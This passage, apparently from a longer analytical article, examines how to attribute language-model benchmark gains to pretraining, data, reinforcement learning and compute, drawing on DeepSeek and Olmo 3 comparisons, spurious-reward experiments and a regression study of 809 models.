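The second step, of 7.6 points, reflects both better training and longer answers. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration, which for Claude 3.7 presumably included extended thinking. It tested OpenAI's models in public configurations, so AECI comparisons between the two companies' models may favour Claude.

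The equal losses also make it unlikely that a better base model explains the points Ord credited to RL in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They don't rule out other changes, such as newer or better fine-tuning examples.

Two of Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, also have nearly the same loss (0.250 and 0.248), but their AECI scores are 169.9 and 174.6. Even if each 0.001 reduction in loss added a full point, better pretraining would account for only 2 of the 4.7 points between them. An unreleased model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored 1.6 points less. The unreleased model may have had less post-training, or an earlier kind of post-training.

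### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

With closed models, outsiders have to infer a shared base from the loss. With some open-weight models they can know it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and has said that it built all four of these models from it:

| | Released | Reasons at length before answering | Public ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | No | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) |
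| R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) |
| V3, updated | March 2025 | No | 137.1 (134.0–138.7) |
| R1, updated | May 2025 | Yes | 142.0 (140.0–143.4) |

DeepSeek also published how it trained R1. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of long reasoning, then ran RL on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. It used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 new examples, fine-tuned the base model on those, and then ran RL again.

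The original R1 scored 6.6 points more than the original V3. Both were built on the same base model, so we can rule out pretraining as a cause of the difference without relying on a loss figure. The difference still combines the effects of everything else that changed, including two rounds of fine-tuning and much longer answers. DeepSeek came closer to isolating the effect of RL with R1-Zero, which it trained by running RL directly on the base model, without fine-tuning it first. But R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, so the effect of RL is still mixed with that of using more computation at inference.

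The 6.6-point difference may also understate the effect of reasoning training. DeepSeek had already used outputs from an early R1-type model to post-train V3, so some of the benefit is in both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

The updated V3 scored 4.0 points higher than the original, which is 60% of R1's lead, although it still answered without a long reasoning stage. DeepSeek said the update used RL techniques from R1. This suggests RL can help a model even without long reasoning, but the intervals of the two V3 versions overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

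R1's measured advantage depends on which version of V3 is used as the model without reasoning training. The original R1 leads the original V3 by 6.6 points and the updated V3 by 2.6, while the updated R1 leads the updated V3 by 4.9. All three comparisons use the same base model, but the gaps differ because DeepSeek kept improving the rest of its post-training. Comparing o3 with GPT-4.1 has the same problem. A shared base removes one confound, but isolating the effect of reasoning training also requires a comparison model whose post-training was equally good in every other respect, and companies have little reason to build one.

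## Using ablations from open models

Companies rarely publish the comparison models that would isolate the effect of one training decision. Academic groups and developers of open models sometimes do, though their models are usually much smaller. An outsider can use these ablations to judge whether a decision could have produced a gain like the one in a closed model.

### How often reports test their claims

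Controlled tests are uncommon even in open releases. Türkoğlu randomly sampled 40 of the 64 eligible release reports linked in the documentation of Hugging Face's transformers library, a widely used collection of open models. Of these, 28 contained a total of 73 claims of something new in architecture or training, and the other 12 contained none.

| Evidence in the report | Claims |
|---|---|
| Comparison with and without the new part, at the same model size, data and tokens | 19 (26%) |
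| Comparison in which other things also changed | 20 (27%) |
| No comparison | 34 (47%) |

Only four reports tested every claim they made. One was the report on OLMoE, a model that uses only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, for each token. To find out whether many small experts work better than a few large ones, the developers varied the number of experts and resized them to keep the total and active parameter counts the same.

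Repeated training runs are even rarer. Four of the 40 reports mention more than one run or give a spread across runs, and all four predate 2024. So readers usually can't tell whether a reported difference is larger than the chance variation between two runs of the same recipe.

These counts are provisional because language models classified the claims and no human has checked their work yet. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read every report, Grok 4.7 decided the cases where their classifications differed, and a script checked that the quotations were real. Grok decided 7 of the 19 claims classified as controlled. Still, at least 18 of the other 54 claims would have to be reclassified as controlled for controlled claims to be the majority. Companies may also have run ablations that they didn't report, but outsiders can't use those.

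### Single changes to a small model

Gundlach and colleagues ran a kind of ablation that most release reports omit. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped out one component at a time. After each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Stabilising the model's internal values before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
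| Updating the weights with the AdamW method instead of the older SGD | 1.67 |
| Representing word order with rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Using the SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Choosing a different learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 |

They then reverted the activation function, the stabilising step, the word-order encoding and the learning-rate schedule together. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a combined factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33. The earlier predicted factor of 21.7 and measured factor of 7.9 also include the move from LSTMs to transformers.

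A likely reason is that removing one part from a modern design leaves the remaining parts mismatched, which does extra damage. Likewise, in the invented example with four scores, dropping the new data from the finished recipe lowers the score by 22 points and dropping the new RL lowers it by 20, but dropping both lowers it by only 30, not 42. Adding up the drops from several ablations may therefore count the same points twice.

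The size of the overlap is less certain than its existence. The factor of 1.33 comes from trend lines fitted to models of several sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, the same four changes gave a factor of 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. An outsider therefore shouldn't apply a fixed discount to published gains.

Their other main finding is that some gains grow with compute. They trained transformers and LSTMs of up to 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to the loss of each design at compute C:

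transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The 1.9 is an estimate of the lowest possible loss on that text. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, which multiplies it by about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. That is why the advantage was about 8 times at one level of loss and 29 times at a lower one.

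The four later changes barely altered the slope of the transformer's curve, so their combined value seemed roughly constant across the sizes tested. A small experiment may be a fair guide to how much one change helps at larger sizes but badly misleading about another. Researchers can check by running the ablation at several sizes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that many past pretraining improvements helped more at larger compute, so small experiments may often mislead.

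Extrapolating to a leading model is much riskier. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023, and estimated a 3,360-fold total gain over LSTMs. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two scale-dependent changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of text. But their measurements start at around 10¹⁶ operations. If the difference between the two exponents is wrong by 25%, the total gain could be from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

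Scale dependence also means that the choice of baseline can create apparent progress. Suppose a company trains larger models each year but always uses the same mixture-of-experts transformer design. Its efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer, because the design's advantage over that baseline is always a factor of 2. When a company reports an efficiency gain, readers need to know which older method it used for comparison.

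Gundlach and colleagues considered only innovations up to 2023 and ran no ablations on datasets. Their rough estimate that better data gave at most a factor of 3 comes from other researchers' work.

### Better data or better recipes?

In September 2026, two researchers tested the effect of training data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe (the model's design and training settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. The researchers trained combinations of recipes and collections from scratch with budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, using the same tokenizer and context length for every model.

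Loss on a single text would not have ranked the models fairly, because they had learned from different texts. The comparison used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7.

The researchers described this as 3.24 times more gain from data, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. That ratio isn't a division of credit. Multipliers combine by multiplication, so shares are easier to compare as logarithms:

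data's share = ln 12.0 / (ln 12.0 + ln 3.7) ≈ 66%.

The yearly figures need similar care. A gain spread evenly over six years has a yearly rate equal to its sixth root:

- recipes: 3.7^(1/6) ≈ 1.24
- data: 12.0^(1/6) ≈ 1.51
- both, if the gains multiply: (3.7 × 12.0)^(1/6) ≈ 1.9

The researchers reported a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, which they measured by comparing the 2019 recipe trained on 2019 text with the 2025 recipe trained on 2025 text. Over six years, that compounds to a factor of about 15, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 44. The full improvement was only slightly larger than the improvement from data alone.

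That result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that the two gains are mostly independent. They tested all 49 combinations of recipe and data at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations, and a formula that added a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add in benchmark points don't necessarily multiply when measured in compute. The unexplained 12% could also be large compared with the recipe effect, the smaller of the two. Each combination had only one training run, so the experiment can't separate interaction between recipe and data from noise.

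The numbers are a weak guide to a closed model for several other reasons, most of which the researchers raised themselves:

- The largest budget was 10¹⁹ operations, tens of millions of times smaller than those of the largest training runs. Small models have little capacity, so they may benefit more from carefully filtered text. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality.
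- Many recipe improvements matter mainly because they keep very large runs stable or make long inputs affordable. Tests on small models miss that benefit.
- The benchmarks favour ordinary English prose. The Pile, a broad collection that includes code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, and a test of programming might have reversed that order.
- The experiment left out synthetic data, expert-written data and all of post-training.
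- The researchers tuned little besides the learning rate, and they thought their error bars for recipes were too narrow.

One reader objected that the researchers should have compared the models by how well they predict text. That would have reduced benchmark noise, but it would have favoured whichever dataset most resembled the text chosen for the test. Another commentator doubted that spending on data from human experts drives much of AI progress, since labs seem to spend far more on researchers and experimental compute. The experiment can't be used to test this, because most of its datasets were different selections from the same web crawl.

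Even so, the experiment makes it harder to assume that "algorithmic progress" means cleverer algorithms. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already argued, without detailed evidence, that much of it was better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now treats this as a serious possibility but warns that estimates in this area are very uncertain.

Without a controlled grid, it can be hard to tell whether a model's data or its training methods raised its score, as a forum debate about DeepMind's Gopher shows. Gopher, from 2021, matched two later model families on HellaSwag with roughly a tenth of their compute. One participant thought DeepMind had been ahead in unpublished methods. Another pointed out that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. Both explanations fit the scores, and telling them apart would require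 training a model with Gopher's methods on the other families' text, or with their methods on Gopher's text.

### Gains from random rewards

RL can raise a score even when the rewards contain no information, which is a particular problem for ablations of RL. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and kept everything else the same. Before RL, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

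| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer that the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

The coin toss works like a placebo in a drug trial. It shows that only 7.7 of the 29.1 points clearly depend on correct rewards, whereas a reader would otherwise naturally credit the whole gain to learning which answers were right.

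The pattern did not hold for other model families. OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random or wrong ones. The results also depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

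Shao and colleagues found part of the explanation in a habit of Qwen's. It often works through a problem by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code. Before RL, it did this in about 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest, which accounts for the starting score:

0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 ≈ 49.4.

After RL with random or wrong rewards, about 90% or more of the answers used code. If the accuracy of each type of answer had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised the score by 11.5 points, to 60.9%. The switch to code can therefore explain only about half of the 21.4 points gained with random rewards. The rest must have another cause, such as higher accuracy within each type of answer.

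Researchers dispute why random rewards have any effect. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability, biases random updates towards whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

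*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two other explanations. One is contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, whereas Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other is that strong models of any family can benefit from random rewards, as some non-Qwen models did. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules, so the review leaves the question open.

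*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that results depend on the input as well as the model. It replaced the maths problems with random tokens and again assigned rewards at random. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens. The paper attributes this to the prompt, which can bring out useful behaviour that random updates sometimes reinforce.

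An RL result from a single Qwen model is weak evidence about a closed model. The evidence is much stronger if the same method also beats a random-reward control, works on another model family and raises scores on new problems.

### Does RL add ability or reliability?

A model can't learn mathematics from random rewards, so the gains from training on them suggest that RL can bring out abilities a model already has. Researchers disagree about whether RL with correct rewards does much more than that.

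The usual way to test whether RL added new abilities is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. If RL raises pass@1 but the base model can solve the same problems within a few hundred tries, RL has mainly made success more frequent. If the trained model solves problems that the base model misses when both get the same large number of tries, RL has probably added something. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that standard RL often improved pass@1 without expanding the range of problems the model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed that range.

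*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why this might happen. When every attempt at a problem fails, RL has no success to strengthen. This is most likely with the hardest problems, where new skills would be most useful. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned selection or order of training problems, can get past this limit.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives evidence for both sides. The researchers examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When they let the original model try each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once, and about 24% of its attempts succeeded on average. But in a separate experiment, 2,000 further steps of RL raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under marking that overlooked formatting errors. The researchers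 treat this as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes another study in which long training with periodic resets led models to strategies the base model lacked. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes a compromise, that RL mostly sharpens skills where the base model already succeeds but may unlock new ones near the limit of what that model can do.

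Some of the disagreement comes from how many attempts researchers give the base model. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt. With 64 attempts, it has only a 6% chance of solving the problem at least once, so the problem will probably count as beyond its ability. With 4,096 attempts, the chance rises to 98%, and the problem counts as something it could already do. Large numbers of attempts can also overstate the base model's ability, because a lucky guess counts the same as a sound solution.

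The dispute matters less for attribution than for predicting whether the gain will recur elsewhere. Even if the base model could solve all 29 problems occasionally, RL still caused the rise in its ordinary score. Without RL, a user would have needed many attempts and a way to recognise the right answer. But if RL mainly makes occasional successes reliable, the same RL will add little to a model that never succeeds or to one that almost always does.

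### Olmo 3, stage by stage

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best public evidence on how much each training stage contributes to a finished model, which experiments on one RL method don't show. The Allen Institute for AI released the models' data, code and intermediate versions, and published scores after almost every stage.

The 32-billion-parameter base model scored 48.4 on a group of mathematics tests after pretraining and 69.7 after mid-training. Mid-training used less than 4% as many tokens as pretraining, but it raised the mathematics score by 21.3 points and the programming score by 9.9. The developers had deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training data. A last stage, which taught the model to handle longer inputs, then lowered the mathematics score to 61.4. Someone who saw only the scores after pretraining and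 after the last stage would find a gain of 13.0 points and miss the 21.3-point rise and the 8.3-point fall that produced it.

The developers post-trained the reasoning version with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RL. They later extended the RL from 750 to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

| 32-billion-parameter model | Fine-tuning | Preference training | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
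|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Preference training raised programming scores more than RL did, while RL did far more for instruction following. The longer RL run more than doubled RL's contribution on IFBench, from 13.2 points to 33.7, but it also erased the entire AlpacaEval gain from preference training. A general statement such as "RL is responsible for most of the improvement" could therefore be true for one benchmark or RL run and false for another.

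The table also leaves out much of what produced the score, because it starts after fine-tuning. The developers fine-tuned the model on more than 2 million examples, and much of the reasoning in those examples came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. The 66.2% on AIME 2025 therefore partly reflects those companies' decisions.

Ettinger and colleagues report that RL helped more after preference training than directly after fine-tuning, so the small step from 70.7 to 72.5 isn't what RL would have added without preference training. They also ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. If they used these benchmarks to choose among the runs, some of the gains may be slightly too high.

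The same team also trained a 7-billion-parameter version, and its results are a small test of how well the effects of each training stage carry over to another model size.

| Change in points | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training, LiveCodeBench | +7.3 | +6.1 |
| First RL run, IFBench | +13.3 | +13.2 |
| First RL run, AIME 2025 | +1.9 | +1.8 |
| First RL run, AIME 2024 | −3.0 | +0.8 |
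| First RL run, AlpacaEval | +1.5 | −4.4 |

Some effects are almost identical at the two sizes and others change sign. The 3-point fall on AIME 2024 is probably more than testing noise, because repeating the test typically moves a model's score by only about half a point. It could still be training noise, since another RL run might have ended differently. One team built both models with similar methods, so effects are more likely to transfer between them than from Olmo to a closed model, where the differences are larger.

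### Applying a result to a closed model

An open ablation can show that a training decision is capable of raising benchmark scores, but an outsider needs separate evidence that the company made that decision. With that evidence, the published number is useful to the extent that the experiment matches the closed model and the researchers ran it well.

Scale is the most obvious mismatch. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained 19 modified transformers and an unmodified baseline, all with 1.2 billion parameters and the same data and settings. Six of the modified models beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. Only two of the six remained significant after a correction for testing so many changes at once. For one of those two, HybridNorm, training broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

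The changes that trained successfully at both model sizes had effects in the same direction at both, but the helpful ones ranked differently. An outsider can therefore trust the direction of a published effect more than its magnitude. They should also look for ablations run at two or more model sizes, because a trend that holds from 1 to 30 billion parameters is better evidence about a closed model than a single result at either size.

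The ablation also has to report benchmark scores, because a change in loss can't be converted into benchmark points with any confidence. One modification that Zhao and colleagues tested, sigmoid attention, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 points.

The base model is harder to match, because companies seldom describe theirs. One option is to collect results from several open base models and report the range. Ettinger and colleagues list mathematics scores for other open models before and after the later stages of their base-model training. The gain was 20.7 points for OLMo 2 32B, 23.5 for Marin 32B and 6.4 for Apertus 70B. Together with Olmo 3's gain of 21.3, these results suggest that such training can add roughly 6 to 24 points. The stages differed in length and content, so the range isn't a confidence interval, but it reflects the uncertainty better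 than any one of the four numbers.

Overlap in the data can make a published gain larger than the gain the closed model got. A company that already trains on well-filtered text would gain little from switching to UltraFineWeb, even though the grid experiment estimated the gain from six years of better data at a factor of 12. The practice problems may also overlap with the base model's training data or with the test. For one set of RL experiments, Ettinger and colleagues removed practice problems that overlapped with the text used in pretraining and mid-training. Outsiders can check for such overlap only if the developers release their data. Otherwise, the best available evidence that a gain doesn't come from overlap is a gain on problems written after training.

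An ablation needs enough training runs to show that there is an effect to transfer. Zhao and colleagues trained their baseline with three seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the data. The average scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, and the best modification, Softpick, led the baseline by 0.9 points in a single run. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so a single run would have to beat the baseline by about 5 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 95% level. Softpick's lead was 4.5 standard deviations. The researchers then trained Softpick with two more seeds, and its three runs together show a significant lead when the test is considered by itself. Few ablations repeat their training runs even this many times.

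The last thing to check is how well the researchers tuned the baseline. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues found that most of the changes that helped were either minor or came from the codebase they used for testing. They suspected that the benefits depended on implementation details. For example, when Gundlach and colleagues trained an LSTM with the settings recommended in earlier work, its loss was 6.5, and turning off one of those settings lowered it to 5.9. Keeping that setting on would have made the transformer's lead look larger. Tuning can also favor the baseline. Zhao and colleagues used the baseline's settings for every modification, so some of the modifications that failed might have succeeded with their own tuning.

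In post-training, tuning the baseline includes finding it a good prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a gain in reasoning from RL should at least exceed what better prompting achieves without training. In *Spurious Rewards*, RL with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 78.5% on MATH-500. But *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same researchers, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, to about 68.8%. Against that baseline, RL's lead is about 10 points instead of 29. The trained model might also have improved with a better prompt, so 10 isn't exact. It is still probably the better starting point for estimating the effect of similar RL on a closed model, because its developer would have tried more than one prompt.

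## Comparing many models by regression

Ablations measure the effect of one decision in models that researchers can afford to retrain. Outsiders can't retrain leading models, but they can collect published scores and estimates of training compute for hundreds of models. They can use regression on this data to estimate how much scores rise with compute, how much scores rise with later release dates at equal compute, and how much scores differ between developers.

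### The equation

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this method to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. For each model,

log-odds of score = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

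- The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score after a correction for random guessing. Scores can't go above 100%, so gains in points shrink near the top, and log-odds allow for this.
- Compute comes from the usual formula based on parameters and tokens, and b is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase.
- The period effect is the advantage of models from a later period over models from the first year, given the same compute and developer. The researchers call it shared algorithmic progress.
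- The developer effect is a company's advantage over small developers, given the same compute and period. This is the "secret sauce" of the title.
- The remainder is whatever is left over for the individual model.

The estimate of b was 0.79. At that rate, ten times more compute raises a score from 50% to 69%, but from 90% to only 95%.

Dividing an effect by b converts it into a compute-equivalent gain. For the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, the effect was 0.692, so the gain was

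10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5.

A developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score.

### At the frontier and away from it

Mertens and colleagues used the equation to break down the rise in the best score, from 30.2% (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% (OpenAI's GPT-4.5). They did the same for the fall in the compute that major developers needed to score at least 15%. Google's Flan-UL2 passed that mark with about 10^23.1 operations, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later passed it with about 10^21.4, a fiftieth as much.

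| Change in log-odds (rounded) | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Period | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Remainder | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, estimated compute grew about 5,000-fold, which predicts a larger rise in scores than occurred. The actual rise was smaller because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the equation predicts and Llama 2 scored higher. The researchers conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier.

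Away from the frontier, better methods made up for the drop in compute, with shared progress and developer advantages contributing about equally. That drop may be exaggerated, though. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it, and 10^21.4 operations is roughly what the retraining alone would take, so the formula may leave out the compute Nvidia spent on the larger model.

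Estimated compute efficiency varied widely between developers. DeepSeek's was 2.3 times that of small developers, and Microsoft's was about 60 times. But the estimates are imprecise for some of the most important companies. OpenAI's is about 10 times, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 550, so the data can't show whether OpenAI had an advantage. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similarly uncertain.

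Models from the same developer also differed widely. After accounting for compute and period, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. For a model with a predicted score of 50%, that range corresponds to actual scores from about 35% to 65%. The equation therefore can't explain why one new model scored five points more than the one before it.

### What "explains" means

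Mertens and colleagues report that differences in compute account for 32% of the variation in scores among all 809 models. Developers account for about 14% and periods for about 7%, which leaves 47% unexplained. These percentages describe statistical variation and don't measure how much each factor caused scores to change.

Such percentages depend on which models are in the sample. If every model had used the same compute, compute would explain none of the variation, even though halving any model's compute would still have lowered its score. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45% of the variation.

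The 80–90% comes from a different calculation, which adds up the parts of the equation for one top model and finds compute's share of the sum. That share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5, but it depends on how much compute is treated as zero. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if the zero point is about 10¹⁸ operations, far below what any leading model uses. A zero point of 10²¹ would lower the shares to about 62% and 84%.

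Calculating a causal share would instead require knowing what GPT-4.5 would have scored if OpenAI had trained it with less compute and changed nothing else. The regression can estimate that score only if models trained with more compute are otherwise like models trained with less, after controlling for period and developer. There are several reasons to doubt that they are.

### Errors in the compute estimates

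Random errors in compute make its effect look smaller than it is, because some of the apparent differences between models are just mistakes. In a simple regression on compute alone,

estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of true log compute among the models and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two. Across a sample as varied as this one, where models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th, the slope would be only about 9% too low. Among models whose true compute also typically varies by a factor of two, the slope would be half its true value. Some of the lost credit may then go to release date, since newer models tend to use more compute.

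An error in the compute estimate for one important model can have the opposite effect. Most of the data on large closed models came from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates, and the figure for GPT-4.5 was 10^27.6 operations. At the AI Futures Project's price for compute, that training run would have cost around $8 billion, more than OpenAI's projected spending on all research compute in 2024. If the true figure was a tenth as large, compute's contribution to the frontier gain falls from 2.9 to 2.1, less than the whole rise.

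When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the top model and compute was still the largest contributor. But their table for this check contains a mistake, because it gives the total rise as 2.5, while the two scores imply 1.8 and the listed parts add up to 1.2.

The slope was also much lower for the half of the major developers' models with more compute (0.47) than for the other half (1.10). Poor estimates for the largest models or diminishing returns could cause this. At a slope of 0.47, a 5,000-fold increase in compute would explain about two thirds of the frontier gain instead of all of it.

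### Better data and staff

Labs with more compute usually also have better data and more skilled staff. Suppose that ten times more compute adds 0.5 to a model's log-odds, and that the better data at labs with that much more compute adds another 0.3. A regression with no measure of data quality would put the effect of compute at 0.8.

The developer effects solve part of this problem. If one company always has better data than another, the developer effect accounts for the difference. But if a company improves its data each time it trains a larger model, the improvement looks like an effect of compute. A company planning its largest run would have good reason to prepare better data for it.

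### Missing models

Companies release only some of the models they train. For example, models trained with 10²⁴ operations might score 40% or 60% with equal chance, and models trained with 10²⁵ might score 50% or 70%. The extra compute would then add 10 points on average. But if companies released only models that scored at least 50%, the released small models would all score 60% and the released large ones would also average 60%, so a regression on released models would show no benefit from the extra compute.

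Models can also be missing from a regression because their training compute is unknown. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ operations. But the data excluded many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no compute estimates. If o1's high score came mainly from training after pretraining and from longer answers, leaving it out would make pretraining compute look like a better predictor of scores than it is.

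Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use to answer. When the researchers added the models back, training compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. Their main result therefore describes an earlier kind of model than today's leading ones.

### What the date effect contains

A date effect includes every improvement that the equation doesn't measure. Suppose newer models score 6 points higher than older ones at equal compute, with 2 points from better design, 2 from better training text and 2 from practice at multiple-choice questions. The regression gives only the 6-point total, and calling it "algorithmic progress" hides the other causes.

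It can also be hard to separate the effects of date and compute. If every 2024 model used exactly ten times as much compute as every 2023 model, any split of the gain between date and compute would fit the data equally well. In real data, the amounts of compute used in different years overlap more, but the problem remains whenever compute grows as methods improve.

The period effects in the 809-model study are another reason for caution. The effect was 0.702 for October 2023 to June 2024 and 0.692 for the period after it, so all the measured shared progress came before mid-2024. Progress on this test may have paused, but the mix of models in the data could also have changed.

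### Giving every model the same practice

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested how much of the effect of a model's date on its benchmark score came from practice with the type of task in the benchmark. Such practice differs from contamination because a model can practise multiple-choice questions without seeing any from the test. The study covered 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them at November 2023, around when developers began to report adding instructions and question-and-answer material to pretraining.

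The researchers first estimated the newer models' lead at equal pretraining compute. Then they fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics examples, and estimated the lead again.

| Benchmark | Lead of newer models | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.3 points | No significant lead |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.1 points | No significant lead |
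| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| MATH level 5 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

On the first two benchmarks, the older models caught up with the newer ones. Two further tests support the idea that practice had caused the gap. In one, the researchers gave practice only to copies of the older models. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, which is similar to the newer models' lead. Giving both groups more practice removed the difference.

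In the other experiment, the researchers changed the format of the questions. On HellaSwag and ARC, a science test, newer models had no significant lead when the researchers scored each possible answer by how likely the model was to write it. When they listed the options and asked for a letter, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. On MMLU, the lead almost vanished when they stopped listing the options. The newer models were apparently better at answering multiple-choice questions, but didn't necessarily know more.

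Practice is still a training decision, so these results identify a cause of the higher scores. Equal practice removed about a third of the newer models' lead on MMLU-Pro, which Mertens and colleagues also used, so practice probably explains some of the 7.5-fold shared progress in their regression on 809 models. It may also explain some of the "secret sauce". Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Llama 2 and the older Pythia family, but none was clearly ahead once all three had the same practice.

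The adjustment works only if the extra practice is enough to make earlier differences in practice irrelevant. The extra practice may have fallen short on MMLU-Pro, where questions have ten options, because most of the practice questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

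The choice of practice data matters even more for reasoning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that fine-tuning one base model on different sets of reasoning examples can give very different scores, so how models rank may depend on the data used. It proposes a form of RL that needs no separate training set. Both methods require training the models, which outsiders can rarely do with closed ones.

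### The best attainable score at a given compute

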